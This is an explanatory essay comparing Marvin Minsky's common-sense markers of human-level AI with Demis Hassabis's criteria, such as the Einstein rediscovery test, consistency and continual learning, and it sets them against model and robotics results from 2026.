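# Minsky's and Hassabis's markers of human-level AI: Nobel-level discovery, creativity and abstract concepts

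## What is a marker of human-level AI, and why do people look for one?

Human-level AI, now more often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), is a system that can do the full range of intellectual tasks people can do, such as following a conversation, learning a new trade or spotting the flaw in an argument. People have argued about how to recognise such a machine since AI research began in earnest in the 1950s. Many have proposed a marker, an observable achievement that would show human-level AI to be near or already here. Alan Turing suggested in 1950 that a machine able to pass for a person in conversation should count. In the "coffee test", which Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* describes as often attributed to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a machine must enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee.

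Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, proposed influential but very different markers. Minsky's was common sense, the everyday knowledge of things and people that a young child already has, while Hassabis's is scientific discovery and invention.

### Why there is no direct gauge

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. Within days Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived, as Revell reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold, as AGI Society noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). About seven weeks later Hassabis said AGI was two to three years away, in an interview summarised in 24matins'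 *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026). All three could consult the same published test results, but they had no shared view of what those results were supposed to show.

The term "artificial general intelligence" has been loosely defined from the start. Mark Gubrud first used it in 1997, for systems that rival or surpass the human brain and could be used wherever human intelligence would otherwise be needed. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) reports that Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, coined it again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's paper. The term originally covered physical work too, such as fixing a car. Most of the field moved to narrower definitions when robotics fell behind the rest of computing, according to Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*.

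The definitions of human-level AI in use today differ enough to shift a forecast by years. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked experts about machines that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Katja Grace and colleagues asked about machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A system that could do most office jobs competently but cost more to run than the staff it replaced might well meet the first definition, but it would not meet the second. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) concludes that much of the apparent disagreement over dates comes from such differences in definition.

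The phrase "human-level" does not specify which humans. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that the term has no fixed reference point, because people differ in schooling, culture and access to tools, and nobody has agreed on which tasks to count. This criticism is fair but matters less in practice, since a researcher can choose a comparison group and state the choice. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, who would take the same tests as the machine under the same conditions.

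*A Definition of AGI* (2025) tries to measure how close AI systems are to human-level ability. It takes ten areas of ability from a long-established psychological theory of human cognition, adapts tests made for people, and scores AI systems against a well-educated adult. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. These scores are useful for comparing models, but they are a less reliable measure of how far AI still has to go, because a different choice of abilities would have produced different percentages. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind have a different list of ten faculties, and they found large gaps in the available tests for several of them, including attention, learning and social cognition.

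Forecasters look for markers, which are achievements they expect only from a system that has human-level intelligence or very nearly has it. Markers are useful because people who disagree on other questions about AI can still agree on whether the achievement has happened. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, recommended putting every prediction about AI into a form that observation could prove wrong. The inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecast that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029 was already in that form, but a forecast of an AI "Omega point" in 2040 was not, because a reader first had to work out what would count as one.

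### Some working vocabulary

Developers train modern AI systems by showing a program many examples and adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs improve. An email spam filter learns this way from messages that users have flagged as junk. A language model is a program trained to predict the next word of a text. The word suggestions above a phone's keyboard come from a small model related to those behind ChatGPT. Predicting the next word after "she left the ice cream in the sun, so it" takes a little knowledge of the world as well as of grammar. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argues in Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that mastering language makes an open-ended range of other tasks possible, and that AGI therefore arrived with the early language models.

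Every model has a knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends. The cutoff matters for markers that involve discovery, because a finding doesn't count as a model's discovery if the training data already described it.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring them. Benchmarks are easy to run and their results are easy to compare, so they dominate reports of AI progress. But *How to test for artificial general intelligence* explains that developers end up tuning their models, at least indirectly, to public test sets, and that any fixed set covers only a small part of intelligence. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that a person who passes an exam such as the bar can usually do a range of other things it didn't test, but that nobody can assume the same of a machine. A benchmark score becomes a marker of human-level AI only when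 someone adds an argument about what the score means.

An AI agent is a system that takes actions towards a goal over many steps, often with tools such as a web browser. Asked to book a flight, an agent would open the airline's site, compare fares and fill in the form, whereas a plain chatbot would explain how to do it. Agents make it harder to say what has passed a test. Burnell and colleagues favour judging the whole system, tools included, but they concede that the same model then looks more intelligent when it has better tools, as if a person became cleverer by picking up a calculator. It is also a mistake to add up the achievements of separate systems. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI disclosed a proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Huang's claim was about Astra, but AGI Society noted that a stronger internal model produced the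 proof, which Astra then formalised and verified.

### Definition, evidence and early warning

People use markers for three different purposes, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

A marker can serve as a definition of human-level AI, so that any machine that passes it counts as human-level. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni treated the Turing test this way in a February 2020 article, which *Response to Oren Etzioni* reproduces in full with a critical commentary. On his reading, human-level AI is achieved when a person cannot tell a conversation with a computer from one with a human. Anyone who accepts this definition would have to abandon it to claim that a machine passed the test but still falls short, and critics who call that moving the goalposts have a point.

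A marker can also serve as evidence of human-level AI without being proof of it. In December 2024 the AI sceptic Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage made a bet using markers of this kind. Their *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, including following the plot of a new film, writing legal briefs without inventing cases, and making Nobel-caliber discoveries with little or no human help. Marcus pays $2,000 to charity if AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027, and Brundage pays $20,000 if it can't. Both agreed that eight would be "strong evidence" of generality. They also ruled out ten completely separate systems, each built for one task, which would have shown very little about generality.

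How much should a pass change anyone's mind? Probability theory gives a compact answer:

odds after the pass = odds before × (chance that a human-level system passes ÷ chance that a lesser system passes)

Suppose an observer gives a system a 20% chance of being human-level (odds of 1 to 4) and believes a human-level system would pass a certain test 90% of the time. If lesser systems would pass it 30% of the time, a pass multiplies the odds by 3 and raises the observer's 20% to about 43%. If lesser systems would pass only 3% of the time, a pass multiplies the odds by 30 and raises the 20% to about 88%. The strength of the evidence therefore depends mostly on whether a system could pass by some easier route than human-level intelligence. Chess is the standard example of a test with such a route. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by methods that were of little use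 for anything else, so its victory was weak evidence of general intelligence, even though chess is hard for people.

The remaining use is early warning, which requires a marker to appear before human-level AI and leave enough time to act. Etzioni called such signs canaries, after the birds that miners took underground to detect bad air. His list included fully self-driving cars and AI doctors that could interview patients and weigh complications as well as read scans. He expected "ample time" to prepare once one of these was achieved. The commentary *Response to Oren Etzioni* objects that a machine with the all-round abilities of a doctor would already be most of the way to human-level AI, leaving little time to prepare. The objection looks right, because an achievement that requires nearly everything AGI requires can be excellent evidence but come too late to be a useful warning.

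Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, offer a more careful way to choose markers. They propose asking experts what current systems cannot do and turning each limitation into a milestone. The experts then draw arrows from each milestone to the ones it would make possible. Good canaries are milestones that have many arrows leading out or lie on the only path to something important. Cremer and Whittlestone drew a map themselves from interviews with 25 experts. On it, the ability to handle abstract concepts (ideas such as "inside" or "symmetry", which apply to cases unlike those they were learned from) comes before the ability to account for things nobody can observe directly, which comes before reasoning about causes. They describe the map as far from definitive and acknowledge that some canaries might fall just before very rapid progress, leaving little warning.

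### Minsky and Hassabis

Marvin Minsky (1927–2016) was an American computer scientist who co-founded the artificial intelligence laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In 1967 he predicted that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved "within a generation". Mitchell judges this forecast clearly overoptimistic in *How do we know how smart AI systems are?*. Minsky imagined a machine that could read Shakespeare but also do everyday things like grease a car and tell a joke.

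Demis Hassabis is a British researcher who co-founded DeepMind, now part of Google. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. In August 2026 he stepped down as chief executive, as Nolan reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026), and became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet. According to Kanchwala in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, he defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. He has proposed testing for it by asking whether a machine given only the physics before Einstein could arrive at Einstein's results.

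Four markers recur in Minsky's and Hassabis's separate ideas and the wider debate: conversation, abstract concepts, creativity and Nobel-level discovery, meaning a scientific finding as important as those that win the prize, whether or not it wins one. Minsky looks for common sense, which practically every adult has, so a machine's failure to show it counts heavily against the machine. Hassabis looks for Nobel-level discovery, which hardly anyone achieves. A machine could match most people at everything they do and never make such a discovery, so failure is weak evidence about whether it has reached the level of an ordinary person. Success could be strong evidence, provided that no narrow system could have made the same discovery.

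## What did Minsky think a human-level machine would be able to do?

In essays, draft chapters and interviews spanning forty years, Minsky described what a human-level machine would do, but he never set a formal test for one. Nearly all of his descriptions are about ordinary life. The best-known one is the least reliable, because he said a journalist had invented it.

### The 1970 list

In *Shaky, the first electronic person*, a November 1970 *Life* magazine feature on the Stanford Research Institute's robot Shakey, Darrach quoted Minsky as predicting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" within three to eight years. The machine would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. It would then educate itself, reach genius level in a few months, and have incalculable powers a few months after that. When Darrach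 checked the forecast with other researchers, many thought the timetable somewhat wishful, and "give us 15 years" was a common reply.

Of the tasks Minsky listed, only reading Shakespeare needs much schooling. Many adults can do the others without special training. The tasks draw on very different abilities, so a machine built only to grease cars couldn't play office politics. Minsky expected the machine to reach genius level only after it had mastered these ordinary tasks.

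The article also described a project that Minsky had begun that autumn with Seymour Papert, his colleague at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They had given themselves two years to make a computer understand nursery rhymes. Papert said it took a page of instructions to tell the machine that when Mary had a little lamb, she didn't have it for lunch. English grammar allows both readings of "had", and a child picks the right one because she knows about pets, meals and what usually happens in nursery rhymes.

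Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed early AI predictions for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, found good reasons to doubt that Minsky made the forecast. One history of AI reports that Minsky wrote a long rebuttal, and another reports that he vehemently denied the statement when he saw it in print. In an interview published in 1997, he called the quotation "made up". He recalled sharing the view of John McCarthy, another founder of the field, that an intelligent machine would take between four and four hundred years. Muehlhauser found no record of Minsky endorsing that range before 1981, so he may not have held that view in 1970.

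Darrach was careless. He misspelled Shakey's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and wrote that the robot could explore the moon for months without guidance, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Bertram Raphael, one of its builders, said that the team never demonstrated anything for Darrach and that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or out of context. In Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues' *Shakey* (2017), Peter Hart, another of the builders, remarks that Darrach "seemed to hyperventilate a bit". The real robot had no arm and worked in half a dozen rooms furnished with large painted blocks. Still, the article had some basis in fact. In its opening scene, Shakey pushes a ramp into place to reach a platform, and Bill Gates, who visited the laboratory as a schoolboy, remembered a film of the robot moving things so that it could go up a ramp.

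The forecast of three to eight years therefore deserves little trust, and it fits poorly with Minsky's other statements. In 1961 he said only that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime", and his written forecast of 1967 had a timescale of a generation. The quotation continued to circulate despite his denial, and the Los Angeles Times (1997) printed it as genuine a quarter of a century later.

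The list of abilities is better supported than the date, because Minsky asked for similar abilities in texts that nobody disputes. In a draft chapter, *Common Sense*, Minsky (2005) wrote that computers could by then beat people at chess, diagnose heart attacks and pilot planes, but that none could "read a book, clean a house, or baby-sit". These tasks overlap with much of the longer list in *Life*, which also calls for language, manual skill and judgement about other people.

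### Why calculus came before building blocks

Minsky chose such humble tasks because AI had learned adult subjects before childish ones, as he pointed out in 1982 in *Why People Think Computers Can't*. In 1956 a program proved theorems in mathematical logic. In 1961 James Slagle's program solved calculus problems well enough to earn an A on an MIT exam, and around 1965 Daniel Bobrow's program solved high-school algebra problems stated in English. No program could stack children's building blocks, rearrange them and put them in boxes until around 1970, when Terry Winograd wrote one that could.

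Minsky begins his explanation by pointing out that much expert knowledge is compact, though it can be very hard to discover. Galileo saw the need for calculus but could not invent it, and any student can now learn it. Slagle's program contained only about 100 facts. Most were rules of algebra and calculus, and a few helped the program choose what to try next by judging which of two problems was probably easier.

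Playing with blocks takes more kinds of knowledge. Winograd's program had to combine on the order of 1,000 facts about shapes, colours, space, time, words and grammar. Minsky thought the variety mattered more than the total, because the different kinds have to work together. Given the instruction "Pick up the block", one part of the program might tentatively treat "pick" as a verb while another checked whether a hand can lift a block. Each added kind of knowledge can interact with all the kinds already there, so six kinds make fifteen possible pairs, and the program needs further knowledge to manage those interactions.

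Two students' programs are weak evidence for a general law. The number of "facts" in a program depends on how the programmer divides up knowledge, and Slagle's program would have needed many more to read its problems in English. Minsky added in a footnote that expert thinking is "certainly not always" the simpler kind.

Still, the early programs tended to succeed at expert tasks by methods that didn't carry over to other tasks. One of Bobrow's problems says that Bill's father's uncle is twice as old as Bill's father, that in two years the father will be three times as old as Bill, and that the three ages add up to 92. The program could work out that Bill is 8 by treating "is" as "equals", without any knowledge that "old" has to do with time. In Edge's *Expertise vs. Common Sense*, Minsky recalled that attempts to extend such programs failed because the programs contained too little knowledge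 of how people use everyday language. By 1980, he said, researchers had thousands of specialised programs but none that could do what a typical five-year-old does. He came to think that starting with such advanced tasks may have been a mistake.

A calculus exam is weak evidence of general intelligence if 100 facts are enough to pass it. If Minsky was right that common sense requires many kinds of knowledge at once, a test of it should be much harder to pass by a trick, which is a reason to prefer common sense as a marker.

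### Einstein and Beethoven as a trap

In the 1982 essay, Minsky also argued against looking to great works first. He wrote that people who doubt that machines can think tend to ask whether a computer could produce Einstein's theories or Beethoven's symphonies, and he called this a trap. Nobody could yet explain how an ordinary composer writes an ordinary symphony, so nobody could say how much harder it is to write a great one. The great work then looks like magic, and people conclude that a machine could never produce it. Minsky thought much of the mystery was in the critic's mind, because a work seems more creative to critics the less they understand about how the artist works.

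Minsky believed that genius was a rare combination of qualities, "none very special by itself". He listed an intense concern with some subject, great proficiency in it, and enough self-confidence to resist the opinion of peers. He claimed that anyone who can follow an ordinary conversation already has most of the mental power of the greatest thinkers.

Minsky's main suggestion for why geniuses are rare, even though the ingredients of genius are common, was that some people get better at learning itself. Most children who spoon sand into a pail care only about filling it. But one child might, by accident, become interested in how her own pail-filling improves. She finds a slightly better way to learn and uses it to find another, and the gains compound until a small early difference becomes enormous. On this account, genius differs from ordinary thought only in degree, although the degree may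 be very large. Other thinkers hold that the greatest ideas need a special kind of step that ordinary reasoning lacks.

Minsky offered no experiment for any of this, and his story of the child and the pail is a guess. If the account is right, however, a great discovery is a poor first thing to look for. A machine would acquire ordinary common sense on the way to genius, and an observer waiting for a new Einstein would miss that more important event. The observer would also have no way to measure progress in the meantime, since a pocket calculator and a competent physicist both fall short of Einstein. Minsky also writes in a footnote that each culture sets a threshold so that only a few people qualify as first-class creators, however small the differences among the contestants. Prizes work in much this way, so a marker based on them partly measures rank among rivals, and the rank needed can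 change while the underlying ability stays the same.

### The string and the missing quartets

In his later writing, Minsky's favourite example of common sense was string. The 2005 chapter lists what comes to mind when somebody hears that a package was tied with string: a string can pull but not push, loose strings tangle, a string breaks when pulled too tight, and the package should be full before it is tied. Every normal child, he wrote, learns millions of such fragments. People seldom state them, because listeners find it annoying to be told what they already know.

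The fragments are also hard to apply. In a 2007 interview with Discover magazine, Minsky gave the example of a program that stores the fact that people don't like to get wet when it rains. But people step into the shower on purpose, so the program also needs some information about why they want to be dry. He guessed that a person draws on perhaps 50 million small remembered cases and somehow finds the five or ten that fit the situation. Douglas Lenat's project in Texas, the largest attempt to write common sense down by hand, had been running since 1984 and had a couple of million entries by then. Machines still could not answer questions about the simple stories in a first-grade reader.

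Minsky returned to the string example in November 2010, in an interview for American public television, NOVA's *Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*. He said that no machine he had heard of could answer a question that depended on knowing you can't push with a string, and that none had the common sense of a four- or five-year-old. When the interviewer brought up Watson, the IBM system then preparing to play the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, Minsky replied that if matching five keywords gives the right answer 80% of the time, a machine can score well without understanding the question or the answer. He made a similar point about ELIZA, an early chatbot that seemed wise because its replies contained so little.

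In the same interview Minsky said he would welcome a machine that could compose ten more string quartets, continuing from where Beethoven stopped. Although this resembles what he had warned against in 1982, he was answering a question about music and didn't suggest that such quartets would be the first sign of a thinking machine. He also set a high standard, since he admired late Beethoven for "getting new ideas". He heard jazz in the second movement of the last piano sonata, a century before jazz musicians took it further. A program that produced more music in the same style by recombining the existing quartets would probably not meet that standard, because Beethoven's next ten would presumably have been different again.

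### The 1970 list in late 2026

Language models can read Shakespeare well enough to paraphrase a soliloquy, explain its puns and argue about Hamlet's motives. They can also say why you can't push something with a string, which Minsky thought most adults would struggle to explain. These successes are less informative than they look because of contamination, the presence in training data of information that gives away the answer to a test. Centuries of commentary on Shakespeare are in print, and so are Papert's remark about the lamb and Minsky's discussions of string. A fairer test would use unpublished questions, such as whether a wet rope that has frozen stiff could push a door open.

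A chatbot can easily tell a joke, but a program could repeat jokes from a book in 1970, so telling a joke is a useful test only if the joke is new and suits the audience. When the NOVA interviewer asked whether a computer would ever laugh at the comedy *Seinfeld*, Minsky replied that some graduate student would probably program one that laughed only at *Seinfeld*. The *Life* article doesn't say whether Minsky meant a verbal or a physical fight, though a chatbot can certainly argue.

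Office politics is harder to judge. A language model will give sensible advice about a jealous colleague, but playing office politics means remembering over months who has offended whom, guessing what people want but won't say, and having something of one's own to gain or lose. No standard test covers this, and social cognition is one of the areas where Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the available tests.

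Minsky's remaining example is greasing a car. In 1970, a mechanic did this by getting under the car, finding the fittings on the steering and suspension, and pumping grease into each. The nearest recent evidence comes from robots doing other practical jobs. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which language models control a simulated humanoid on ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practises every task five times and may keep only the notes and code it has written. It is then tested on ten new scenes per task, with different rooms, lighting and details. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of the 100 scenes.

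The changed scenes make this a better test of common sense than the string question, because a model can't pass by remembering a published answer. A score of 61 is remarkable for a program trained mainly on language, but it is well short of what anyone would accept from a mechanic. The simulation also leaves out much that goes wrong when working with real grease and bolts.

Some of the remaining failures look like missing common sense. In October 2026 a simulated contest called RoboColiseum compared four leading general models with programs built specially for robots, as the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 reported in *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*. The general models scored far higher at following instructions and understanding space, but all four did worse than the best specialist at handling objects, in tasks such as opening doors, pouring and stocking shelves. In one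 trial a model correctly recognised a cooking pot but gripped it too awkwardly to lift it. When told to grasp the handles, it lifted the pot steadily with both hands. A young child knows what handles are for, and the model's training text must have included this fact many times, but the model did not apply it until told to.

Progress is now very fast. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), from a company that evaluates robot software, follows five benchmarks and measures the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time. That share rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, and then to 43% in the next three months. Language models now hold the top two places in Playground's ranking, ahead of every system designed for robots. Playground credits the change to GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Neither model took part in the October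 contest, which may be why its results seem to contradict these. Robots are still slow, and most of the tasks on real robots remain unsolved. Playground calculates that if the pace since September holds, the top system will within a year finish nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading real-robot benchmark, though three months is a short period to project from.

Williams (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, describes how an OpenAI employee connected the earlier GPT-6 Astra to a cheap robot arm and some paintbrushes and asked it to copy a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. The fifth attempt was strikingly good. A single demonstration by the model's own maker can't show how often this would work, but it suggests that a general model may learn to paint a picture before anyone can trust it to cook.

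### Where Minsky's ordering held and where it failed

Minsky expected machines to acquire expert skills before childlike ones, and he was right about anything involving hands. A month after OpenAI disclosed its Navier–Stokes proof, the best general models were still worse than specialist software at opening doors. The gap he described in 1982 between calculus and building blocks had become much wider, because machines had improved at expert work and their physical skills had not caught up.

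Minsky's ordering did not hold for common sense expressed in words. He thought a machine would need 20 or 30 different ways of solving problems, with a manager to choose among them, and he told NOVA that researchers who relied on a single method were in a sense wasting their time. He was particularly dismissive of neural networks, the networks of adjustable numbers on which today's language models run, and said in 2007 that they could not do logical reasoning. Yet training these networks to predict text gave them a lot of everyday knowledge that nobody had entered by hand. The same training also helped with algebra and law, so first-grade stories and college examinations were no longer separate problems.

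A defender of Minsky could reply that the robot results support part of his argument. In the RoboColiseum contest, Astra put blocks into a box in all four layouts when it had a record of its earlier actions. Without the record, it succeeded in only two. In the other two, it picked up the block and then kept repeating the same failed movement. In 1982 Minsky complained that programs tried things without working out what had gone wrong, and he predicted that machines would need to reflect on their mistakes. Astra's failure fits his description, though four layouts are very few. But the remedy was a better memory for one general model, which is very different from the 20 or 30 separate methods he had in mind.

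His account of genius has been a worse guide to which abilities would come first. If great thinkers have ordinary common sense in an unusual balance, a machine should master ordinary life before it does great work, but machines have solved famous mathematical problems while still handling pots clumsily. Minsky's other argument explains this better: mathematics may be very hard for people and still need few kinds of knowledge, as calculus did for Slagle's program. Discovery's value as a marker therefore depends on what it requires. If it requires common sense, it will arrive late but be strong evidence of general intelligence, whereas if it requires only deep knowledge of a narrow field, it can arrive early and is little evidence that the machine could look after a child.

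## What does Hassabis say a true general intelligence must do?

One of Hassabis's signs of general intelligence is transfer learning, which means using knowledge from one domain to do better in a different one. In a short recording, *Demis Hassabis: Transfer learning is key to AGI*, he gave the example of board games. He had played so many that when somebody taught him a new one, he could use rules of thumb from the others straight away. He called transfer learning the key to general intelligence and said that no machine could yet do it.

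He thought machines would get there by acquiring knowledge "abstracted away from the perceptual details of where you learned it from". For example, a chess player who has learned to give up a piece for a stronger position can try the same idea in a card game, because it doesn't depend on the board or the pieces. The recording has no date, so it is unclear when he first held this view. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with the Google executive James Manyika, he still listed learning a new game among the things language models could not do.

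### From playing Go to inventing it

In January 2025 Hassabis told an interviewer that his benchmark for AGI had always been more ambitious. He said a system should be able to invent its own scientific hypotheses as well as prove existing ones. Programs could play the board game Go at world-champion level, but he asked whether one could have invented Go, or arrived at relativity from what Einstein knew. He thought the systems of the time were still far from that kind of inventiveness.

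Hassabis made the same distinction about mathematics when talking with Manyika. He thought solving a hard problem was impressive, but that it was much harder to come up with a question as good as the Riemann hypothesis, Bernhard Riemann's 1859 conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers. He considered finding the right question the hardest part of science.

Hassabis's criteria for choosing problems at DeepMind help explain why invention is so much harder for AI than skill. He looks for an enormous space of possible answers, enough data or a good enough simulator to learn its structure, and a clear objective. Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions, a program can play itself as many times as needed, and every game ends in a win or a loss. Predicting a protein's shape is similar. An average protein has roughly 10³⁰⁰ possible shapes, biologists had worked out about 150,000 structures for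 a program to learn from, and the right shape is the one with the lowest energy.

The search space for a new game as elegant as Go is also enormous, but nobody knows how to write down the objective. A program could check that the rules don't contradict each other and that games end within an hour or two, but it could not easily check whether people would still find the game absorbing after two thousand years.

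AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, found strategies in 2016 that professional players had missed for centuries. In a conversation at Stanford University, which McDowell (2026) published, Hassabis said he had been waiting for AI to produce something novel like this before applying it to science, but added that there were higher levels of creativity. He told Manyika that he would want several examples of real invention, such as new physics or a conjecture that mathematicians agreed was deeply meaningful, before he would consider a system even a candidate for AGI.

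Agreement of this kind can take a long time. Mathematicians took many decades to see how much depended on Riemann's conjecture, and people might take as long to recognize the importance of a machine's best question. A test with a known answer avoids this delay.

### The Einstein test and its versions

In a rediscovery test, researchers give a system only what people knew before a discovery and see whether it can make the discovery itself. Hassabis's version, now widely called the Einstein test, uses relativity as the discovery. He has described it with at least three different knowledge cutoffs. With Manyika, he suggested training a system on nothing later than 1910 and seeing whether it could produce general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity. He said the answer for current systems was "clearly no". In India in February 2026, he moved the cutoff to 1911 and kept general relativity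 as the target.

Hassabis made a bigger change that May at Google's annual developer conference. According to Mentat's *The Einstein test*, he proposed stopping the training data before 1905, giving the model the puzzling experimental results of the period, and asking for special relativity, Einstein's theory of how motion affects measurements of time and length. A model trained up to 1910 or 1911 would already have special relativity and would have to extend it to gravity. The May version gives the model less to start with, but the target is closer because other physicists had already found much of the mathematics by 1905. Passing this version would therefore be somewhat weaker evidence of an Einstein-like leap. It doesn't seem to have replaced the other version, since Kanchwala was still describing the test with the 1911 cutoff in October.

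Reports disagree about where in India Hassabis proposed the test. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* (2026) places it at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, which ran from February 16 to 20. Zaruko's *The Einstein Test* (2026) places it at the Indian Institute of Science in Bengaluru, in an interview with Varun Mayya on February 17. The institute's record, IISc's *Fireside Chat* (2026), confirms that Mayya moderated a conversation with Hassabis there that day. Bengaluru is more likely. Zaruko describes the interview as part of the summit, which would explain why a reporter placed it in New Delhi. Hassabis also spoke in New Delhi that week and may have repeated the idea there.

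The two 2026 accounts differ more importantly on how much a pass would prove. Asia Business Daily quotes Hassabis as saying that a system that derived general relativity "would be AGI". With Manyika, he said that examples of invention would only make a system a candidate, and that scientists would then have to search it exhaustively for flaws. The second position is more careful and fits better with his other statements, since a program that derived general relativity but couldn't do an everyday task such as planning meals would not meet his own definition of AGI.

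Hassabis says a true general intelligence must match everything that the architecture of the human brain is known to be capable of, even though nearly everyone would fail a test that demanded an Einstein. He argues that the human brain is the only proof that general intelligence is possible, and that the same kind of brain produced the great scientists, artists and philosophers. In an interview at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, reported in heise's *Google DeepMind CEO*, he said that AGI must have all human cognitive abilities, "And I mean all", and mentioned Einstein, Picasso and Mozart.

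No individual person meets this standard. Burnell and colleagues, at Hassabis's company, proposed a far lower one: comparing machines with a representative sample of adults. A system could outperform everyone in that sample and still fall short of AGI as Hassabis describes it. His forecasts are therefore for a more demanding form of AGI than many other people's are.

### Gold medals and simple sums

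Hassabis's other main requirement is consistency. In 2025 Deep Think, a version of Google's Gemini model, reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Yet Hassabis told Manyika that the same kind of system could fail at elementary mathematics when somebody worded the question slightly differently. Researchers call this pattern jagged intelligence, meaning that a system performs very well on some tasks but fails at others that people find easier. He said in New Delhi that a true general intelligence "shouldn't have that kind of jaggedness" (Mathrubhumi, 2026). In Versolexis' *The Future of Intelligence*, he told the mathematician and broadcaster Hannah Fry that jaggedness was one of the main things to fix before AGI.

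Hassabis describes a system that solves one version of a problem but fails an easier one. This matters more than an occasional arithmetic slip, which mathematicians also make. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why AI Still Cannot Match the Human Brain* gives his reason, which is that human experts don't fail at easier versions of problems they have mastered. A machine that does has probably solved the harder version differently from how a person would, in which case its medal is a poor guide to what else it can do.

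At Stanford, Hassabis recalled Kasparov's match against Deep Blue, which took place while Hassabis was a student. Kasparov impressed him more than the machine did, because Kasparov could compete with a supercomputer and also speak five languages, take part in politics and drive a car, all with the same brain.

This requirement brings Hassabis close to Minsky, because a machine's failures at ordinary things count against it, however brilliant it is elsewhere. It is also hard to test, since no list of passed tests can show that a system has no weaknesses left. One practical measure is how easily people find the gaps. In the conversation with Manyika, Hassabis said that the average person could very easily think of things language models couldn't do, such as playing chess to an amateur standard. The model that mishandled a cooking pot in October 2026 suggests that gaps like this were still easy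 to find that autumn, at least in physical tasks.

### What he thinks is missing

Hassabis often says that a general intelligence must learn continually, which means it must go on learning from experience after training ends. At Davos he said that today's AI has a "goldfish brain". A chatbot can look something up on the web and use it in its answer, but the information doesn't change the model and is gone by the next session.

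Memory within a session is a related problem. A model works from a context window, the stretch of text it can take into account at once. Hassabis said that the brain picks out what matters and processes only that, whereas models treat everything in the window equally, which is wasteful and expensive. He also thinks, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, that models can plan a short series of steps but not years or decades ahead.

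The remaining item is a world model, an internal model of how physical things behave. In the July 2025 Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Demis Hassabis*, Hassabis said that a true AGI would need one. He said that five or ten years earlier, he would have thought a system probably had to act in the world, through a robot or at least a simulation, to learn that a glass pushed off a table may shatter and spill. But Veo 3, Google's video generator, had learned much of this kind of common sense, which also interested Minsky, from videos.

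He was similarly surprised by how well transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, work on text. He said at Stanford that this was the only scientific development of the past 15 years he hadn't expected. He suspects that words carry more information about the physical world than linguists had assumed, and that models get some more from the people who rate their answers during training. In both cases he had overestimated how much direct experience a machine would need. He could be making the same mistake with his current list, and some of the missing abilities may need no special invention.

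Hassabis himself leaves that possibility open. In an interview published by CMSWire, he said he was sure that today's type of model would be part of AGI, and that the only question for him was whether it would be a key component or the only one. According to Stellar Moments' *Demis Hassabis* (2026), he thought at Davos that one or two more breakthroughs were necessary. He means large breakthroughs, which he compared, with Manyika, to the transformer and to deep reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error learning method that DeepMind used for Atari games and Go.

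### The dates he has given

In January 2025, Hassabis said that AGI was probably three to five years away, or 2028 to 2030. By the middle of that year, TIME reported his estimate as five to ten years and called it rather pessimistic by industry standards. He gave the same range at Davos in January 2026, which meant 2031 to 2036.

Hassabis's estimates then shortened quickly. In April, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), he thought AGI was very likely within five years and said computing power was the biggest obstacle. In May, at Stanford, he predicted it for 2030, plus or minus a year. In October he told the Wall Street Journal, "I'm updating nearer and nearer," and predicted AGI in two to three years, which means late 2028 to late 2029.

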